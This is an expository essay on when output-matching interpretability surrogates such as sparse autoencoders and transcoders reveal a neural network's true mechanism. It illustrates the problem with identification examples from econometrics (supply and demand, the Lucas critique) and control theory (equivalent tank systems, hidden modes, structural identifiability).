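# When does an output-matching surrogate reveal the original network's actual mechanism?

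## What surrogate models are and what it means to share a mechanism

Insertion sort and selection sort are programs that return the same sorted list but reach it by different steps. Someone who saw only the inputs and outputs of one program could write a perfect imitation of it and still have its steps wrong. Researchers face a similar problem when they try to explain neural networks. A trained network is hard to interpret, so they often fit a second, more readable model to reproduce its outputs or internal values, and then study that model instead. The trained network is the *original* and the second model is the *surrogate*. The question is when a surrogate that matches the original also reveals the original's *mechanism*, meaning the intermediate quantities the network computes and how each depends causally on the others.

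The problem is easy to overlook because papers tend to describe their findings as facts about the original network. Ladner and Althoff (2026) point out in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that when researchers say some circuit in a language model performs a comparison, they are often describing a surrogate.

### Layers, neurons and superposition

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum. For one token at layer $\ell$, leaving out the earlier tokens that attention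 also takes in,

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell} = x^{\ell} + \text{Attn}^{\ell}(x^{\ell}), \qquad x^{\ell+1} = x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell}).$$

This running sum is called the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares it to a shared memory. After the last layer, the network converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token.

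Training sets the network's weights. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights on a particular input. In a simple MLP, one matrix expands the incoming vector into a longer one, a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero) acts on each entry, and a second matrix shrinks the result back to the original size. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron.

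Interpreting an MLP neuron by neuron is often difficult because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, so the properties have to share dimensions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case. Two properties, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder reads the positive part of $h$ as the first property and the negative part as the second. It errs only when both are present, because they cancel and both look absent. If each property is present independently on 1% of inputs, that happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the decoder recovers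 about 99% of the variance of each property. The best linear decoder recovers 50%, however rare the properties are. Sharing therefore causes little error when properties are rare, provided that the readout has a threshold, as it does in all the surrogates described below.

This premise is in dispute as of late 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an October essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes the classic examples of unreadable neurons to architectural faults and weak tools, and proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons are legible as they are. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to the output and found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) argues against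 this view by measuring how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions nearly unchanged. The share falls as models grow, but the count rises, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) takes a middle position, expecting this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. If that is right, there is still good reason to untangle the residual stream with a surrogate, but less reason to replace the MLPs.

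### Three kinds of surrogate

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) takes a vector of activations $x$ and rebuilds it from a small number of pieces:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one *feature*. The matching row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that the feature reads, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that it writes. There are many more features than dimensions: McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a public release of surrogates for Google's Gemma 3 models, trained SAEs with between about 16,000 and a million features. Their basic loss is

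$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_0,$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of features that are not zero and $\lambda$ is the price of each. The function $\sigma$ varies. Early SAEs used ReLU and penalised the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty) instead of their number. TopK keeps only the $K$ largest activations, and JumpReLU sets to zero whatever falls below a learned threshold. In every version, training rewards rebuilding the vector from few features. Nothing in this loss concerns what the network does with the vector next.

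A **transcoder** has the same form but a different target. It takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs with ReLU and the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1.$$

The transcoder is trained to match the MLP's output while keeping total feature activation low. The loss depends on the combined output of the MLP's neurons, but not on their individual activations. Some transcoders drop the activation penalty and fix the number of active features instead. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) does this with TopK. Its "skip" variant also adds a linear term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, so that the features don't have to represent the linear part of the MLP.

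Transcoders make connections between features easy to compute. The direct contribution of a feature in one layer to a feature in a later layer is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of the direction it writes and the direction the later one reads. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same on every input. With an SAE on each side of an MLP, the path between two features runs through the MLP's nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection changes from input to input. But the dot product describes the transcoder, and Shi and colleagues note that it applies to the original network only to the extent that the transcoder approximates the MLP, and that the attributions come with no bound on the error.

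A **cross-layer transcoder** (CLT) drops the restriction that a feature may write only to the layer it replaces. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built at Anthropic, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and may contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

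With $y^{\ell}$ for the real MLP output at layer $\ell$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLT}} = \sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of everything that feature $i$ writes, over all layers taken together. The tanh flattens out, so a feature that is clearly on costs about the same however strongly it is on, and the penalty comes close to counting features. Training therefore rewards getting all the MLP outputs right with few features across the whole network. One feature that writes to ten layers is cheaper than ten similar features in a row, which makes for shorter explanations. It also allows shortcuts that the original may not take.

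Ordinary transcoders are called *per-layer* transcoders (PLTs) when they need to be distinguished from other kinds. They are still used to trace circuits. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses PLTs with 163,840 features each for Alibaba's Qwen-3 models.

### The replacement model and how to score it

Replacing every MLP in the original with its transcoders, while leaving attention unchanged, gives a *replacement model* that can run on text by itself. This is a hard test of the transcoders because they learned from the original's activations but now receive activations that earlier transcoders have slightly distorted, and the errors can compound. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, and its replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They tested only tokens that the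 original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy ones.

To study a single prompt, the paper uses a *local* replacement model. This model keeps the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values from the original's run on that prompt, and adds back at each layer exactly what the transcoders missed. Its outputs therefore match the original's perfectly, however good or bad the transcoders are. The match is thus no evidence of a shared mechanism, and the paper explicitly says that it doesn't guarantee one.

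Three numbers recur in reports on surrogates.

- **FVU**, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the mean squared error of the reconstruction divided by the variance of the target. If the target's variance is 4 and the mean squared error is 1, the FVU is 0.25.
- **L0** is the average number of features active at once. If three tokens activate 3, 5 and 4 features, the L0 is 4.
- **KL divergence** measures how far the predictions move when the surrogate is in place: $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, with $p$ for the original's next-token probabilities and $q$ for the altered model's. If the original gives two tokens 0.5 each and the altered model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is about 0.51. Identical predictions give 0.

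That 18-layer CLT had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% at an L0 of 88. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had an error of 21.7% at an L0 of 235.

A surrogate with a low FVU can still have a high KL divergence, and vice versa, because a large error in one direction may have little effect on later layers while a small error in another may matter a lot. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons of each MLP in Gemma 3 4B and passed the result through one trained linear map. This surrogate had a better KL divergence than the transcoders but a substantially worse FVU. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. Calling a surrogate "accurate" is therefore ambiguous unless the metric is specified.

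### Representation and computation

None of these scores directly measures mechanism, and how much that matters depends on what the surrogate is a model of. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) draws a distinction that much of the later argument relies on. The note is informal, and Olah expresses low confidence in all of it, but the distinction is conceptual and does not depend on the note's experiments.

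An SAE models a *representation*. Its features are one way of writing down a vector that the original network computed. A ship's position can be given as latitude and longitude or as distance and bearing from a lighthouse, and both are correct even if one is awkward for a given purpose. Similarly, an SAE whose features are readable and account for the activations can correctly describe what the activations contain and still make the network's next step hard to follow. A good reconstruction also doesn't establish whether the network *uses* what the activations contain.

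A transcoder models a *computation*. It replaces a step that the original network carries out, and it may compute that step differently. Even if all its features are readable and its error is low on the *fitting distribution* (the inputs on which it was trained), it may produce the MLP's output by a method that the MLP does not use. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even with zero error on the training distribution, their CLT could have learned a different function, whose outputs could then differ from the original's on unfamiliar inputs. Olah admits that he underrated how large a change the field made when it moved from SAEs to transcoders.

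Each transcoder has to reproduce the original's values at its own layer, so the surrogate cannot diverge for twenty layers and then recover the right answer. Returning to the sorting example, Olah suggests that programs forced to match their memory after every step would probably have to be the same program. That seems roughly right for per-layer transcoders, although the computation inside a single layer can still differ. The argument is weaker for CLTs, whose features can skip layers.

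Olah also separates faithfulness from *simplicity*. A surrogate may use the right mechanism but divide it awkwardly, for instance into hundreds of features where one continuous quantity would be enough. That makes the surrogate harder to understand, whereas an unfaithful surrogate leaves the reader with a false belief.

### Three strengths of "same mechanism"

"The surrogate uses the same mechanism" can mean at least three things, and the sorting programs show how they differ. Insertion sort takes each item in turn and inserts it in order among the items before it. Selection sort repeatedly finds the smallest unplaced item and swaps it with the first unplaced item. As an example, both start with the list 3, 1, 2.

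**Same outputs.** Both programs return 1, 2, 3. On this list even their memories agree: each holds 1, 3, 2 after the first step and 1, 2, 3 after the second. So Olah's suggestion needs many lists to work with, because one run can match at every step and prove nothing. (From 3, 2, 1 the programs do part ways: insertion sort goes to 2, 3, 1 and selection sort straight to 1, 2, 3.)

**Same response to interventions.** An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an internal value, made to see what changes downstream. If we stop both programs after the first step on 3, 1, 2 and overwrite the last item with 0, each holds 1, 3, 0. Insertion sort then finishes with 0, 1, 3. Selection sort has already fixed the first item, so it finishes with 1, 0, 3. The intervention distinguishes the two programs, which the full record of the undisturbed run could not do.

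**Same intermediate steps.** Two programs can respond identically to every change in their input and still compute different intermediate values. For example, one program computes $2x + 2$ by doubling $x$ and then adding two, and another adds one and then doubles. Their outputs agree for every $x$, but the intermediate value is $2x$ in the first and $x + 1$ in the second. For a transcoder, $x$ is the layer's input, and the intermediate values are those computed inside the layer. If the transcoder and the layer differed in this way, a claim about what the layer does to its input would still hold, but a claim about the quantities it computes along the way would not.

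Most working definitions in the field are based on interventions. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" for the extent to which the surrogate and the original respond alike to perturbations. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. Showing that the model's behaviour stays intact when a reconstruction replaces the real activations meets only the fourth level. To meet the sixth, which they also call mechanistic faithfulness, an account must predict the effects of changes it was not fitted to. Researchers prefer interventions for a practical reason, which is that comparing intermediate steps directly requires already knowing the original's steps, and hardly anyone does outside toy networks. But readers will correctly take a sentence such as "the model first identifies the country and then recalls its capital" as a claim about intermediate steps.

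The next sections cover the checks in the order a careful reader would make them: whether outputs or weights could be enough to answer the question, what the surrogate's training rewards, what the surrogate leaves out, how it behaves on new inputs and under interventions, and whether the method finds the right answer in cases where the answer is known.

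## Ask whether outputs could settle the question: lessons from econometrics and control theory

Before measuring how well a surrogate fits, a researcher should ask whether even a perfect fit would reveal the original network's mechanism. Economists call this the identification problem, and they have worked on it for more than a century because they can seldom experiment on the economies they study. Control engineers faced the same problem when they tried to infer a machine's internal workings from its inputs and outputs. Definitions and small examples from both fields carry over fairly directly to neural networks.

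### What it means to identify something

*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the many meanings of "identification" in econometrics, defines the problem in terms of two quantities. Let $\phi$ be everything we could learn from unlimited data of the available kind, and let $\theta$ be what we want to know. Then $\theta$ is *point identified*, or identifiable, if only one value of $\theta$ is consistent with $\phi$ and the assumptions. Two models are *observationally equivalent* if they imply the same $\phi$. So we can show that $\theta$ is not identifiable by finding two observationally equivalent models that satisfy all the assumptions but have different values of $\theta$.

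Assuming unlimited data separates identification from the problems of noise and small samples. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the term "identifiability" in 1949, wanted this separation, as Basse and Bojinov (2020) recount in *A general theory of identification*. A year later, *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950) stated the limit that no statistical method can infer something the exact distribution of the observed variables doesn't imply. Identification is therefore the first thing to check.

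The encyclopedia article *identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) gives a simple example in which a variable $X$ has mean $\mu_1 - \mu_2$. Unlimited observations of $X$ will show that the difference is, say, 3, but not whether the two values are 5 and 2 or 10 and 7. If we also assume that $\mu_2 = 3\mu_1$, the values must be $-1.5$ and $-4.5$. The observations determine the variance of $X$ without any such assumption, so the same data can fully answer one question without answering another.

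The same goes for surrogates. Let $\phi$ be the original's output on every possible input. If $\theta$ is the list of intermediate values that the original computes, the two programs for $2x+2$ in the previous section show that $\theta$ is not identifiable. But if $\theta$ is whether the output ever depends on the third word of the prompt, $\theta$ is identifiable, and any surrogate with exactly the same outputs will give the right answer.

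*Set identification* lies between these extremes. The data rule out some values of $\theta$ without singling one out. Lewbel's example is a survey that records only the share of their budgets people spend on food. If the average is 15%, the average share for clothing must be between 0 and 85%. This interval, called the *identified set*, is wide but informative, and deriving it requires no doubtful assumptions.

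Some ambiguities don't matter. Suppose a model predicts whether people will buy a product from a score, such as twice their income plus their age, and passes the score through an unknown increasing function. If we double both weights and stretch the function to match, the predictions stay the same. Economists remove this ambiguity with a *normalisation*, a choice of units or labels such as setting the first weight to 1. Lewbel points out that whether a normalisation is harmless depends on its use. If the score stands for the number of dollars a person would pay, its scale is a fact about that person, so we can't choose it freely. Similarly, if we double a transcoder feature's activation and halve its writing direction, it adds the same vector to the output. A claim about what the feature adds therefore doesn't depend on the choice of units, but a claim that it is "twice as active" as another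 feature may only reflect that choice.

### Supply and demand

A market is the textbook case of failed identification. Let $p$ be the price of some good and $q$ the quantity sold. The demand curve gives the quantity buyers want at each price, the supply curve gives the quantity sellers offer, and the market settles where the two are equal. Here are two markets with different curves.

| | Market A | Market B |
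|---|---|---|
| Demand | $q = 10 - p$ | $q = 14 - 2p$ |
| Supply | $q = 2 + p$ | $q = -2 + 2p$ |
| Undisturbed | $p = 4$, $q = 6$ | $p = 4$, $q = 6$ |
| Buyers pay a tax of 2 | $q = 5$ | $q = 4$ |
| Buyers want 2 more at every price | $p = 5$, $q = 7$ | $p = 4.5$, $q = 7$ |

Without the tax, both markets have a price of 4 and a quantity of 6 every day. The tax adds 2 to what buyers pay on top of the sellers' price $p$, so supply and demand balance in market A when $10 - (p+2) = 2 + p$, which gives $p = 3$ and $q = 5$. In market B they balance when $14 - 2(p+2) = -2 + 2p$, which also gives $p = 3$ but $q = 4$. Sales therefore fall twice as much in market B as in market A, and nobody could have predicted this from records of the untaxed markets.

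Random variation doesn't help by itself, even though real curves shift a little from day to day and produce a cloud of points. Dufour and Hsiao explain that if two equations both hold, so does any weighted combination of them. Market B's demand curve is 1.5 times market A's demand curve minus 0.5 times its supply curve, and market B's supply curve is the same mixture with the weights swapped. If market B's random shifts are the same mixtures of market A's shifts, the two markets produce the same cloud of points.

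Economists have made mistakes over this question. Lewbel relates that in 1915 Philip Wright noticed that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was actually a supply curve. Demand had shifted while supply stayed the same, so the observed points traced out the supply curve.

Wright's correction also points to the cure. Suppose buyers' incomes affect how much they want to buy but have no effect on sellers. When incomes rise, demand moves and supply does not, so the old and new observations both lie on the supply curve. In the last row of the table, quantity rises by 1 in both markets. Price rises by 1 in market A and by 0.5 in market B, so the slopes of the supply curves are $1/1 = 1$ and $1/0.5 = 2$, which is correct. In general, if supply has slope $a$, demand has slope $b$ and one unit of income raises demand by $c$, then

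$$\frac{\text{change in } q}{\text{change in } p} = \frac{ac/(a-b)}{c/(a-b)} = a.$$

The assumption that income does not appear in the supply equation is an *exclusion restriction*. It rules out mixtures of the two equations, because combining supply with any amount of demand would bring income into the supply equation. The demand equation has no such restriction, so its slope stays unknown until someone finds a variable that moves only supply, such as the weather for a crop. The method also requires $c$ to be nonzero. If income hardly moves demand, the formula divides one tiny change by another and noise dominates the estimate. Economists call income a weak instrument in this case.

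Partial knowledge can still be useful. Suppose we know from income changes that supply is $q = 2 + p$, but know only that demand slopes downwards. A tax of 2 then leaves the quantity somewhere between 4 (if buyers are extremely sensitive to price) and 6 (if they don't react at all). A mill owner who needs to know whether sales will stay above 3 can tell that they will without identifying the demand curve.

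With a single demand-shifting variable, we can't use price and quantity data to test the exclusion restriction that the variable doesn't affect supply. With two such variables, each gives its own estimate of the supply slope, and if the estimates disagree, at least one assumption is false. Koopmans and Reiersol call restrictions beyond those needed for identification *overidentifying*, and treat them as testable. They also warn that assumptions should come from prior knowledge of the phenomenon, and possibly from simplicity, but not from "the desire for identifiability". For surrogates, this warning raises the question of whether anyone has established that sparsity, the assumption SAEs and transcoders rely on most, holds in the original network, or whether researchers adopted it because it yields tidy features.

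Identification can depend on how the data are distributed. Koopmans and Reiersol consider two quantities related by a straight line, both measured with normally distributed (bell-curve) errors. If the true values are also normally distributed, the data are compatible with any slope. The slope is unique if the true values follow some other distribution, because lopsidedness and other higher-order features of the data then carry information that a bell curve lacks. A method can therefore succeed on one dataset and fail on another under the same assumptions.

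### The Lucas critique

Even a correctly estimated relation can fail as a guide to action. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the large forecasting models of the time could forecast the next few quarters well but provide no useful information about the effects of a new policy.

Lucas's best-known example concerns inflation and output. Sellers see the price of their own good but not the general level of prices. When their price is higher than they expected, they can't tell whether their good has become more popular or whether all prices have gone up, so they hedge and produce somewhat more. Suppose that output exceeds its trend by half a percent for each percentage point of unexpected inflation. If inflation has averaged 2% for years, sellers expect 2%, and the data will follow the line

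$$\text{output above trend} = 0.5 \times \text{inflation} - 1.$$

According to this line, raising inflation to 6% should lift output 2% above trend. But if the government keeps inflation at 6%, sellers come to expect it, the line becomes $0.5 \times \text{inflation} - 3$, and output returns to trend while inflation stays high. A new policy can also change the slope, which in Lucas's model depends on how much of the variation in prices is specific to one good rather than shared by all goods. In this example, the slope is 0.5 when the two kinds of variation are equal, and it falls to 0.25 if a new policy triples the shared variation.

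The errors can be large. Lucas also examined an investment tax credit, which earlier estimates had treated as permanent. In the extreme case, firms expect the credit to disappear right away and rush to use it, and Lucas calculated that its effect is then about seven times that of a permanent credit. For a credit that lasts a year on average and returns after five, the factor is about 4.5.

Lucas distinguished this problem from poor estimation. He argued that the true relation itself changes when the policy changes, because people adjust their decisions to the policy. Economists still dispute how often this explains the failures of actual forecasting models. Either way, a good forecasting record under one policy is weak evidence about what will happen under another.

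The Lucas critique applies only loosely to neural networks. A trained network's weights don't change when someone feeds it strange text, so a literal version of the critique needs something that does change them, such as further training. But a fitted relation still reflects both the mechanism and the conditions under which the data arose. If two properties of a text always occur together in the fitting distribution, a surrogate may use one where the original uses the other, and the difference won't show in the outputs until a text has only one of them.

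### Two machines with the same response

An example from control theory is closer to a network because it concerns the internal arrangement of a machine. Suppose a tank loses water at a rate equal to its level $x$ and gains water at rate $u$, so its level changes at the rate $x' = -x + u$. Engineers summarise such a system by its *transfer function*, an expression in a variable $s$ that determines the response to every input if the system starts from rest. For this tank it is $1/(s+1)$, and for a tank that leaks twice as fast it is $1/(s+2)$. Transfer functions multiply when one system feeds another, and they add or subtract when a gauge adds or subtracts the systems' outputs.

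There are now two ways to build the same response, because

$$\frac{1}{(s+1)(s+2)} = \frac{1}{s+1} - \frac{1}{s+2}.$$

In the *series* plant, everything that leaks out of the slow tank runs into the fast tank, and a gauge shows the fast tank's level. In the *parallel* plant, each tank receives the full inflow $u$, and the gauge shows the slow tank's level minus the fast tank's. If both plants start empty and receive a constant inflow of 1, both gauges read $\tfrac12 - e^{-t} + \tfrac12 e^{-2t}$ at time $t$ and settle at 0.5. The gauges also agree for any other inflow.

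Suppose we now disconnect the fast tank, so that the gauge gets nothing from it. The series plant's gauge drops to 0, because the fast tank was the only route to it. The parallel plant's gauge climbs to 1, because the fast tank no longer subtracts from the reading. As with the sorting programs, we needed an intervention to tell the two plants apart.

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, worked out how far this ambiguity extends for linear systems. The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines its future behaviour. Here it consists of the two water levels. A *state-space realisation* of a response is a set of equations that produces it,

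$$x' = Fx + Gu, \qquad y = Hx,$$

where the matrix $F$ gives the effect of the states on each other, $G$ gives the effect of the input on the states, and $H$ gives the output $y$. If we describe the state in new coordinates $\bar{x} = Tx$, where $T$ is any invertible matrix, we get another realisation with

$$\bar F = TFT^{-1}, \qquad \bar G = TG, \qquad \bar H = HT^{-1}.$$

This is a *similarity transformation*, and it never affects the relation between input and output. The two plants are an example. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the slow and fast levels in the series plant. If we define $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$, we get the equations of the parallel plant: $z_1' = -z_1 + u$ and $z_2' = -2z_2 + u$, with output $z_1 - z_2$.

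A realisation is *minimal* if no other realisation with the same response has fewer states. Kalman proved that, for systems whose equations don't change over time, all minimal realisations of a response are related by similarity transformations. Outputs therefore identify the number of states (two, here) and the rates at which disturbances die away (1 and 2), but not the coordinates.

By Lewbel's test, the choice of coordinates is a harmless normalisation for someone who wants to predict the gauge reading, but a substantive claim for someone who wants to know how the pipes are connected. An intervention on one plant can be translated into an intervention on the other, but the translation can be odd. For example, disconnecting the fast tank in the parallel plant corresponds to moving the gauge from the fast tank to the slow one in the series plant. Similarly, a researcher who switches off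 a feature in a surrogate should ask what change that corresponds to in the original network.

Kalman's theorem covers only linear systems, and Kalman wrote in 1963 that nothing was known about the nonlinear case. His paper notes that Edward Moore had found much the same thing for finite automata, which are simple machines that step between a limited number of states. Neural networks are nonlinear, so two networks with equal outputs may differ by more than a change of coordinates. The linear case is better read as a favourable one, and even there the ambiguity is large.

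### Parts that never reach the output

Another problem is that the real system may not be minimal. Friedland's textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability* gives an example with four states. The input affects only the first and third states, and the output depends only on the first and second. The fourth is connected to neither. Only the first state therefore contributes to the system's transfer function, which is $1/(s+1)$.

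Engineers call a system *controllable* if the input can steer all of its state, and *observable* if the output reflects all of its state. Kalman's main result is that the response from rest determines only the part that is both controllable and observable, up to a change of coordinates, and leaves the other parts, called hidden modes, undetermined.

Hidden modes can be dangerous. One of Kalman's examples has three modes and the transfer function

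$$\frac{s-2}{(s+1)(s-2)(s+3)} = \frac{1}{(s+1)(s+3)}.$$

After the cancellation, it looks like a well-behaved system with two states, but the cancelled factor belonged to a mode that grows like $e^{2t}$. If noise shifts that mode by one millionth, the deviation will reach about 485 after ten units of time, yet it won't affect the output as long as the equations hold exactly. Kalman describes this happening on analog computers, which simulated equations with electrical circuits. A hidden unstable part would grow unnoticed until the voltages went out of range and the computer stopped working. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blamed many incorrect stability analyses in the literature on engineers' habit of treating the transfer function as a complete description.

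Lecture slides by Karl Johan Åström (2019), *Feedback Fundamentals*, show how to expose such a mode. A process with transfer function $1/(s-1)$ is unstable by itself. A controller with transfer function $(s-1)/s$ seems to fix it, since the factors cancel and the response to a command becomes $1/(s+1)$. On a plot, the output rises smoothly to its target. Then Åström applies a steady disturbance at the input of the process instead of at the command. The response to that is $s/((s+1)(s-1))$, which is unstable, and after five units of time the output has passed 70. The slides' advice is to look at all the responses of a system and to build in test points where engineers can inject signals. (Feedback can also drive apart two systems that look alike in ordinary use, a subject for the section on new inputs.)

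A network could carry internal values that have no effect on its output for ordinary text, and a surrogate fitted only to outputs need not include them. Fitting to internal activations, as SAEs and transcoders do, is an advantage here, at least for values that vary in the training data. But the surrogate can also have redundant parts. Kalman remarks that when a simulation has more states than it needs, the character of the extra ones depends on how the engineer derived the equations, not on the observed response. Similarly, features that contribute little to a surrogate's output may reflect the training method more than they reflect the original network.

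### Inputs that vary enough

So far we have assumed that the observer can try every input. In practice, the inputs may vary too little to identify even what is identifiable in principle. Suppose we know that a plant has a transfer function of the form $b/(s^2 + a_1 s + a_0)$ and want to find $b$, $a_1$ and $a_0$. For the tanks, the transfer function is $1/(s^2 + 3s + 2)$. If the inflow is a constant 1, the gauge settles at 0.5, and that reading determines only the ratio $b/a_0$.

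A sine wave is better but still not enough. If the inflow oscillates at frequency 1, the gauge oscillates at the same frequency once the start-up effects have faded. We can then measure the size of the swing and its delay, but these two measurements can't determine three numbers. For instance, $2/(s^2 + 6s + 3)$ gives exactly the same swing and delay at that frequency, but under a constant inflow it settles at $2/3$ instead of $1/2$. An input that contains both a constant part and a sine wave would tell these two systems apart.

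Engineers call an input *persistently exciting* when it keeps varying in enough ways to determine all the parameters of interest. The timing of measurements also matters. Kalman notes that sampling at regular intervals can destroy observability if the interval matches the period of one of the system's own oscillations. For example, a pendulum that swings back and forth once a second looks motionless if it is checked exactly once a second.

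The fitting distribution plays this role for a surrogate. A billion tokens are plenty for properties that vary independently across them, but of little use for a property that hardly varies. More varied inputs can distinguish $1/(s^2+3s+2)$ from $2/(s^2+6s+3)$, which respond differently, but no input can distinguish the series plant from the parallel plant.

### Structural identifiability

It would be useful to know which of these two situations one is in before collecting data. Bellman and Åström (1970) introduced the concept of structural identifiability for this purpose in *On Structural Identifiability*. They wanted to know how much input-output measurements can reveal about a system's internal structure, and which experiments would determine its internal couplings uniquely. They were particularly interested in compartmental models, which biologists use to follow a substance as it moves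 between parts of the body.

A modern version of the definition appears in Ovchinnikov, Pogudin and Thompson (2019), *Input-output equations and identifiability of linear ODE models*. A parameter is structurally identifiable if the model's equations, noiseless data and sufficiently exciting inputs determine it uniquely. Their running example has two compartments, which we can think of as blood and tissue. A doctor infuses a drug into the blood at rate $u$ and measures its level $y$ in the tissue:

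$$x_1' = -(a_{01} + a_{21})x_1 + a_{12}x_2 + u, \qquad x_2' = a_{21}x_1 - a_{12}x_2, \qquad y = x_2.$$

Here $a_{21}$ is the rate at which the drug passes from blood to tissue, $a_{12}$ is the rate at which it returns, and $a_{01}$ is the rate at which it leaves the body. To see what the data can reveal, we eliminate the blood level $x_1$, which nobody measured. If we write $S$ for the sum of $a_{01}$ and $a_{12}$ and $P$ for their product, this leaves

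$$y'' + (S + a_{21})\,y' + P\,y = a_{21}u.$$

Good data will determine only the coefficients of this equation. The coefficients give $a_{21}$ and the product $P$ directly, and then the sum $S$, but they don't determine which rate is which. If the sum is 4 and the product is 3, either the drug leaves the body at rate 1 and returns from the tissue at rate 3, or the reverse. With $a_{21} = 1$ and a steady infusion of 1, the tissue level settles at $1/3$ in both cases, but the blood level settles at 1 in the first case and at $1/3$ in the second. That difference matters to the patient if the drug is toxic in the blood.

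The identified set in this example has only two members, so the parameters are *locally* identifiable. The data would reveal small errors in the rates, but not whether we had chosen the wrong member of the set. A blood sample would settle which member is correct, and so would prior knowledge, for example that this drug always leaves the body more slowly than it leaves the tissue. More tissue samples or a more precise instrument would not help. Ovchinnikov and colleagues report that existing software for detecting this problem reaches wrong conclusions for some models.

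Kalman's change of coordinates gives a test for structural identifiability. Travis and Haddock (1981), in *On Structural Identification*, use the fact that the parameters of a controllable and observable system are identifiable if and only if no change of coordinates turns it into another system of the permitted kind. Knowing something about the structure helps because it narrows the set of permitted systems. If we know that the two water tanks are in series, we can rule out the parallel plant. The readings then also determine the order of the tanks. Under a constant inflow of 1, the last tank must end up leaking 1, so the gauge settles at 0.5 if the fast tank is last and at 1 if the slow tank is. But this only works if we know the gauge's scale, because if the gauge might be showing half the true level, either order could have produced the same readings.

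Whyte, in *Model structures and structural identifiability*, describes how the biostatisticians Cox and Huber fitted a model to counts of malignant cells in a patient and found two sets of parameters that matched the counts equally well. When they used both to predict what would happen if the patient's exposure to carcinogens fell, the predicted counts differed substantially. Whyte notes that this ambiguity may not matter to someone who only wants to fill gaps between existing observations. It does matter to someone who wants to estimate unmeasured quantities, predict behaviour under new conditions or choose between actions, and many of the reasons for interpreting a neural network are of this kind.

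The test assumes that the model's structure is correct and that the data are unlimited and free of error. A model that passes may therefore still be impossible to determine from real data, as Whyte says. If a model fails, it will almost certainly not give a unique answer.

### What a closer fit can and can't do

Observationally equivalent surrogates get the same score on every metric that compares outputs. Lowering a surrogate's FVU from 0.2 to 0.01 therefore rules out rivals that fit worse, but not those that fit equally well. Because real surrogates never fit perfectly, the remaining candidates include everything within the margin of error, which is a larger set than the exact equivalents the theory describes.

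Each of these examples needed something besides a good fit to reach a unique answer. Sometimes it was a structural assumption, such as that income has no effect on sellers, and the answer is then only as reliable as the assumption. Richer inputs distinguished the two transfer functions that agreed at one frequency, while telling the two plants apart required an intervention. In the drug example, it was enough to measure one more variable, which enlarges $\phi$. Measuring more variables is unusually easy in a neural network, because anyone who has the weights can record every activation.

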